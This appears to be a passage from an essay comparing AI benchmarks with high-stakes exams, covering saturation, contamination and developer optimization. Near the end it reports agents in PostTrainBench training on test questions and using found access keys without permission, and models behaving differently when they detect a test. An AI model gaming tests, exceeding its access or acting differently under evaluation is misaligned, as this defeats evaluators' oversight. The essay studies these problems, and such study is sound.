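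The third method is to have a program generate questions on demand. It might take a word problem about buying pens and change the names, prices and quantities each time. A model can still learn the pattern even though it cannot memorize the answers. Koretz and Béguin describe a study of GRE mathematics questions in which people found close variants of a question easier than questions that used the same mathematics in a different style. A good generator therefore has to vary the task as well as the numbers, because every version of the pen problem tests the same kind of task.

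### How quickly benchmarks wear out

However well evaluators protect a benchmark, it eventually stops separating the best models. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied this "saturation" in 60 text-only benchmarks. They measured how far apart the top models' scores were relative to the uncertainty in those scores:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

Here s₁ and s₅ are the scores of the best and fifth-best models, and SE is the standard error of the difference between them. S is close to 1 when the scores are too similar to tell the models apart. The researchers counted a benchmark as highly saturated if S was at least 0.7.

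By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated. The share was 43% among benchmarks less than two years old and 55% among those more than five years old, though that difference could easily be due to chance. When the researchers considered many features together, a benchmark's age and number of questions predicted saturation most consistently. Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated, and those with more questions tended to be less so.

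The figure of 29 depends heavily on how the researchers calculated uncertainty. To stop a few very large benchmarks from dominating the results, they treated every benchmark as if it had only the square root of its actual number of questions. Suppose the best model scores 92% on a benchmark of 10,000 questions and the fifth-best scores 90%. Treating this as a test of 100 questions gives a standard error of 4 points and an S of 0.78, which counts as highly saturated. With all 10,000 questions, the standard error is 0.4 points and S is almost zero.

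When the researchers repeated the analysis with the actual numbers of questions, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category, out of five. The ranking from most to least saturated changed much less, so it is more trustworthy than the count. Larger benchmarks looked less saturated partly because, in the formula, more questions always mean a smaller standard error.

Akhtar and colleagues found that private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones, and concluded that evaluators should not rely on secrecy alone to keep a benchmark useful. That is sensible advice, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study could have missed a large benefit from secrecy. Even if secrecy halved the risk of saturation from 50% to 25%, there would be about a one-in-four chance that at least two of the four private benchmarks would be saturated.

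Keeping test questions private is meant to make a high score more believable, but it should not be expected to prevent saturation if models are improving. A class that has learned algebra will do well on an algebra test whether or not anyone has seen the questions.

Most other supposed safeguards did little better. Benchmarks with open-ended answers were about as saturated as those with a fixed set of answers, such as multiple-choice tests. Multilingual benchmarks seemed to last longer than English-only ones, but they were 16 months younger on average. Benchmarks that experts had written or selected were less saturated than others of a similar age, possibly because experts can write harder questions.

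### Real progress or leaked questions?

Two benchmarks can be equally saturated for different reasons. Suppose three models each score 95% on an old benchmark, and evaluators then give them two new sets of questions.

| Why the model does well | Old questions | New questions of the same type | New questions of other types |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has learned the subject | 95% | 94% | 91% |
| It has practiced the question type | 95% | 93% | 70% |
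| It has memorized the answers | 95% | 65% | 63% |

In the first case, the benchmark has served its purpose, and evaluators can move on to a harder one. Akhtar and colleagues point out that saturation is good news when a benchmark measures a real ability and models have mastered it. Evaluators need more varied questions in the second case and new ones in the third. A harder benchmark might not help in those two cases if developers could soon practice its format or memorize its answers too.

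Akhtar and colleagues could not separate these explanations, because they had the models' published scores but did not test the models on new questions. Their measure can also be high when all the models have similarly low scores. Five models that all score about 30% may be impossible to rank even though none has mastered the task. Replacing that benchmark could be a mistake, since later models' scores might again differ enough to rank them.

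The researchers recommend that designers decide in advance when they will revise or retire a benchmark, for example once the best models' scores are too close to tell apart. A fixed rule would make it harder for a developer to abandon a benchmark just because its new model did badly.

### Why OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, the programming benchmark described earlier. The company had released it in 2024 as a more reliable selection from an older set of tasks, and it had become one of the main tests of programming ability.

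Akhtar and colleagues summarize two problems that OpenAI reported. First, many of the tasks that models often failed had faulty tests that rejected working fixes. Some of these tests accepted only one way of solving the problem, while others checked for things that the problem report did not specify. Second, the tasks came from public software projects that were likely to be in training data, and scores increasingly reflected how much of that material a model had been trained on.

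Faulty tests lower scores and exposure to the original fixes raises them, and together they make the highest scores particularly hard to interpret. Suppose 10% of the tasks require a detail that a programmer could not work out from the problem report, such as the exact name of a new function. A model that solved every task well but had never seen the original fixes would score about 90%. A weaker model that remembered them could score higher, so scores near the top of the scale would reflect memory more than skill.

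The problems with SWE-benchVerified therefore went beyond difficulty. Flaws in the benchmark caused some of the remaining failures, and models may have solved some tasks from memory. Checking the tasks more carefully could have fixed the tests, but the original solutions would still have been public.

Despite OpenAI's decision, published comparisons still included SWE-bench Verified scores for later models, such as the 95% for Claude Fable 5 mentioned earlier. A score that high does not prove that a model has seen the answers, because a very good programmer can often guess what a project's maintainers want. Evaluators could test whether it has by giving it problems that the same projects reported after its training ended.

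## How far an AI model resembles an exam student

People who warn that AI benchmarks will go the way of high-stakes examinations usually have an argument like this in mind:

1. Examination systems optimize students toward a sample of a domain.
2. Developers who build models around benchmarks do the same to the models.
3. The harms of examination systems come from that optimization.
4. AI development will therefore show the same harms.

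The last step also assumes that a model responds to this pressure much as a student does. That assumption needs checking, because the two learn very differently.

### Do examinations optimize students toward a sample?

New York's predictable state tests are good evidence that they can, and so are the Korean workbooks, whose translated passages some students memorized. A defender of examinations could reply that these tests were badly designed. If students cannot guess what will come up, their best preparation is to study the whole syllabus. Massachusetts tested far more of its standards than New York did, so a standard that a teacher skipped there was more likely to be tested. In Andhra Pradesh, students even improved in subjects that earned their teachers no bonus.

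That is a good reason to use unpredictable questions, but every examination also leaves out skills its format cannot test. Even if the CSAT took its English passages from anywhere, students would still not have to speak. Examinations therefore do lead students to focus on the sample being tested, though much less when the questions are varied and hard to predict.

### Who adapts to a benchmark?

A student takes the examination and benefits from a good result. An AI model takes the test but gains nothing from its score, while the company that develops it gains customers and investment. The company's researchers decide what the model will learn, much as teachers do for students.

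Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a rival company, told Dwarkesh Patel in the interview *Ilya Sutskever* that developers pretrain models on all the data they can get but have to choose particular tasks for reinforcement learning. He thinks they often take inspiration for these tasks, perhaps without meaning to, from the benchmarks on which they want the next model to look good. Patel replied that human researchers who focus too much on benchmarks do the real reward hacking. Sutskever was partly repeating what he had heard about other companies, but his account fits the evidence that developers choose their data mixes by benchmark results.

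Benchmarks also have fewer safeguards than examinations. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody supervises the test or checks who is taking it. A team can train on the test questions, submit as many times as it likes and publish only its favorite results. The paper treats examinations more as a model than a warning, and recommends making benchmarks more like the SAT, with secret questions and monitored conditions.

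Developers' best reply is that they aim at many tests, not one. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks. The number matters because more tests can cover more of a domain. If a domain has 100 topics and each test covers 20 at random, one test leaves 80 topics uncovered, while ten tests drawn separately leave only about 11 on average (100 × 0.8¹⁰). A student preparing for all ten would therefore have to learn nearly everything.

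Real benchmarks, however, do not sample topics at random. Many need answers that a program can check, which favors subjects like mathematics and programming. If all ten tests drew on the same 40 topics, the other 60 would never be tested.

Developers also answer to paying users, which is a bigger difference from a cram school. A cram school's customers pay for the score, so a family gets what it paid for even if the student enters medical school knowing little biology. A business that pays for an AI programming tool can cancel if the programs it writes don't work. In South Korea's national model contest, the benchmark leader lost its place because of users' ratings.

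User satisfaction is an imperfect check because developers can optimize for it too, as they did with votes on Chatbot Arena. But a developer whose models do well only on public benchmarks risks losing customers, so it has reason to run private tests that resemble its customers' work. Benchmark-driven development is most like exam preparation when a company is getting a model ready for its release report, and least like it when the company is fixing problems that customers have complained about.

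### Does anything stand between the test and the training?

*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser et al., 2026), an essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, argues that AI is more vulnerable to this problem than schools are. In a school, somebody has to study the test, work out how to prepare for it and carry out the plan. People often do this badly or ignore an obvious way to raise scores. With AI, the essay argues, "nothing stands between evaluation and the model's adaptation to game it." Benchmarks feed directly into the reward that training maximizes, and models adapt while the evaluation is still under way.

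An ordinary benchmark can influence a model only through later training, so the claim about adapting during the evaluation is wrong for such benchmarks. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists four ways questions can end up in training data, and these are the first four rows below. The remaining rows come from Sutskever's account and the research on benchmark competition.

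| How a benchmark influences training | Who makes the decision |
|---|---|
| Developers collect web pages that include the benchmark's files | Nobody, if the filters miss them |
| They collect blog posts or teaching materials that discuss the questions | Nobody, if the filters miss them |
| Fine-tuning data contains similar questions and answers | Whoever assembles the data |
| A developer adds the questions on purpose | The developer |
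| Researchers write training tasks inspired by the benchmark | The researchers |
| A team tries several versions and keeps the one with the best score | The team |

People make most of these decisions and could decide differently. The accidental routes come closest to what Gasser and colleagues describe. Their example is OpenAI's disclosure that several benchmarks had ended up in GPT-4's training data by mistake. But OpenAI had failed to filter them out before training, which does not show a model adapting to a test while taking it.

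To make it harder to train on the test, many benchmarks have a public set of questions for quick experiments and a private set to which AI companies have only restricted access (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). Companies also search for copied test questions, but these searches miss many that have been reworded. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 for "semantic duplicates," examples that would teach a model to solve a test question even though the wording is different. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, had at least one, as did 76% of problems from the programming contest site CodeForces. The best standard filter caught only 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates and under 0.3% of the MBPP ones.

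Some duplicates of test problems are not leaks. One MBPP problem, writing a function that flattens a nested list, is an ordinary programming exercise, and a student who learned it from a textbook would not be cheating. But the team also found exact copies of about half of a logic puzzle benchmark, which are much harder to defend. Olmo's developers have since corrected the mistake.

Gasser and colleagues' argument works better when AI agents do the training. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), an agent gets a small model, a benchmark and ten hours on one processor to raise the model's score. Some agents trained the model on the test questions. Others downloaded a model someone else had trained, or found access keys and used them without permission to generate data.

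Researchers are now actively developing AI agents that train other models. *LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization* (2026) contains instructions for an agent to get the highest average score across six benchmarks, including GSM8K and AIME. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a way to produce many such assignments, which developers can use to make models better at training other models.

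No person has to understand the test in these experiments. But the agent does the teacher's job, and the model it trains still does not change while answering questions. A person also wrote the agent's instructions and could have told it to do well on tests it would never see. Gasser and colleagues are therefore wrong that nothing stands between the test and the model, but they may be right that less will as developers automate more of the work.

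They recommend that every major evaluation expire unless somebody confirms that it still measures what it should. This advice does not depend on the stronger claim, because it would be sensible even if people made every decision about training.

### Which harms come from optimization?

Examination systems cause several kinds of harm, and not all of them come from preparing students for a test that covers only a sample of the domain. Two hypothetical changes help separate these harms. In the first, every student gets a place at an equally good university, but officials still judge schools by their scores. In the second, places remain scarce, but the examination tests the entire domain.

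| Harm | With enough good places for everyone | With a test of the entire domain |
|---|---|---|
| Score inflation | Remains | Mostly disappears |
| Neglect of untested skills | Remains | Disappears within the domain |
| Spending to outrank other families | Mostly disappears | Remains |
| Exhausted students | Much less common | Remains |
| One bad day decides a student's future | Mostly disappears | Remains if there is only one sitting |

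Third graders in the audited American school district were not competing for scarce places, yet their mathematics scores were inflated. Even if the gaokao were a perfect test, families would still compete for rank, and their children would still study late into the night.

In the gaokao, families push children to optimize for the test because good university places are scarce, and that optimization inflates scores. A critic of examinations could therefore fairly object that scarcity and inflation can't be separated there. But competition for customers puts AI developers under pressure too, so the comparison with examinations predicts inflated benchmark scores even without a scarcity of university places.

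Most of the harm that high-stakes exams do to students does not carry over to AI models. A model has no childhood to lose to exam preparation, and a developer can repeat a test that went badly. Some wasteful spending could carry over, as when several companies each pay for nearly the same training tasks, but that waste comes more from competition between companies than from any flaw in the benchmark.

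The harms that do carry over also fall on different people. An inflated exam score usually helps the student and harms a better candidate. A company may also benefit when its model's score is inflated, but its customers have to deal with the model's mistakes.

### How the two learners differ

Even the same kind of optimization could affect a model and a student differently.

| | Student | Model | What this changes |
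|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Remembers a small part of the practice material | Can retain answers and patterns from a vast amount of text | Inflation could be worse in models |
| Time | Has a limited number of hours | Its developer can buy more computing power | Narrowing could be milder in models |
| Breadth | Studies a few school subjects | Trains on a large share of what people have written | Narrowing could be milder in models |
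| Retesting | Is slow, and practice affects the next result | Is cheap and leaves the model unchanged | Models are easier to audit |
| Copies | Is one person | Can run as many nearly identical copies | One flaw can affect every user |

The evidence about memory most strengthens the comparison between an AI model and an exam student. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on near-copies of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Its score rose by about 20 percentage points on both that half and the half it had not seen, but it did not improve on a related benchmark of detective puzzles. Scores still rose by 10 to 11 points when duplicates made up only about 4 in every 10,000 examples, the rate the team estimated for real training data.

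This looks more like coaching than memorizing answers, because the model improved on unseen questions but not on a different test. But Olmo 3 was barely better than guessing on the detective puzzles before the training, so they may have been too hard to show any improvement. The training examples also included worked solutions by a stronger model, which may account for part of the gain. Results on the other benchmarks varied.

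Developers sometimes report much smaller effects. *IronLLM* (2026) compared scores on full benchmarks with scores on only the questions that did not overlap with the training data. On most benchmarks the difference was at most 2.5 points, and the report concluded that contamination had little impact. But this check can miss the kind of inflation found in MuSR. Suppose training on near-copies of half the questions raises a model's score from 60% to 80% on both halves. Removing the overlapping half leaves the score at 80%, so the check shows no effect even though the score is 20 points too high.

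Models may also learn the style of a good answer without the substance. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) argue in *Machine Psychometrics* that this is one reason AI makes the old problem of coaching worse. A model can write "I may be wrong" and still be badly overconfident, though the paper does not measure how often this happens. Students do something similar when they memorize elegant phrases for the gaokao's English essay, but a model has far more examples to imitate.

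The effect of a model's breadth of training is less clear. Sutskever compares two students who become good at programming contests. One practices for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique, while the other practices for 100 hours and does nearly as well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. Sutskever thinks models are like the first student, only more so, because developers collect every contest problem they can find and then generate more.

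There is some evidence for this pattern among students. At one of China's best universities, students who had taken the gaokao once earned better grades than repeat candidates with the same score. But the student who needed only 100 hours is probably more talented, which could explain the better career. The comparison does not show that the other 9,900 hours harmed the first student. For a buyer, a model's score means more when the model had little preparation for that particular test.

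Patel asked what the second student had been doing before those 100 hours, since a model also has its pretraining to draw on. Sutskever replied that pretraining has no real human counterpart. A 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the data a model has and knows much less, but in his view understands what they do know more deeply. Since those remarks in 2025, models have solved famous open problems in mathematics, which a learner who had only memorized contest techniques could hardly have done. A model can be much broader than any exam student and still have gained some of its benchmark score from coaching.

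Auditors and developers can easily retest an AI model, whereas no examiner could ask a student to sit the gaokao 16 times in a week. If luck moves a model's score by about 4 points from one run to the next, an auditor can reduce that to about 1 point by averaging 16 runs. But a developer can run the test 16 times and publish the highest score.

A model's hidden weaknesses are more dangerous because its copies share them. Suppose a company has three people check each contract, and each misses a certain kind of error 5% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss such an error about once in 8,000 cases (0.05³). Three copies of a model with the same 5% miss rate might all miss it for the same reason, so the combined rate could be as high as one in 20. Students from the same cram school may also share weaknesses, but far fewer. However, a developer that finds a model's weakness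 can correct it in every copy at once.

### Effort and awareness during a test

Students do not always try their hardest. In *Measuring Success in Education*, Gneezy, List and colleagues (2019) offered money to students in two American and four Shanghai high schools for doing well on a mathematics test. The students learned about the money just before the test, so it could affect their effort but not their preparation. An earlier version of the study, with three Shanghai schools, gives these results.

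| | Average gain from payment, out of 25 questions |
|---|---|
| United States | 1.36 to 1.59 |
| Shanghai | 0.22 to 0.25 (could easily be due to chance) |

The American students' scores rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. Gneezy and colleagues estimate that a similar improvement on PISA would have moved the United States from 36th to 19th in mathematics in 2012. This assumes that students in other countries would not also have tried harder, and two American schools cannot represent the country. But the researchers make a convincing case that a low-stakes test can understate what some students know.

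This result gives some support to Phelps's complaint about audits. The American students in this experiment gained about as much from effort alone as Chicago's students gained in reading under the high-stakes policy. They were older than the Chicago students, so the comparison is rough, but effort could plausibly explain a good part of what looked like learning or inflation in Chicago. Effort is less of a concern in the district with the anonymous tests, where results on the parallel form suggested that students were trying.

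A model does not need payment to do its best on a mathematics problem. But recent models can often detect that they may be taking a test, which can change their behavior. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, in 96% of runs the model considered whether it was being evaluated. The figure comes from coverage of AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) by ifeng, a Chinese news site.

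A model may suspect that it is being tested without changing what it does. Anthropic reported that in 43% of transcripts from its own audits, Mythos 5.2 seemed to treat the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema objects that Anthropic does not say how much the model's behavior changed, or whether for better or worse.

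Another LessWrong post, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), by peralice, did measure a change. On one task that tempted models to cheat, Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. Peralice describes these results as very tentative, and a single task cannot show how the model behaves in general.

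The American students did worse on an unpaid test than they could have, while Fable 5.2 behaved better when it had been told about the test. An audit may therefore underestimate what students know but overestimate how honest a model will be in ordinary use. This is less of a problem for ordinary benchmarks, because knowing that a mathematics question comes from a test does not help anyone solve it. If a benchmark has a flaw that a model could exploit, knowing about the test might even make the score more accurate by discouraging the model from exploiting it. For tests of honesty and safety, evaluators need to compare the results with what the model does in ordinary use.
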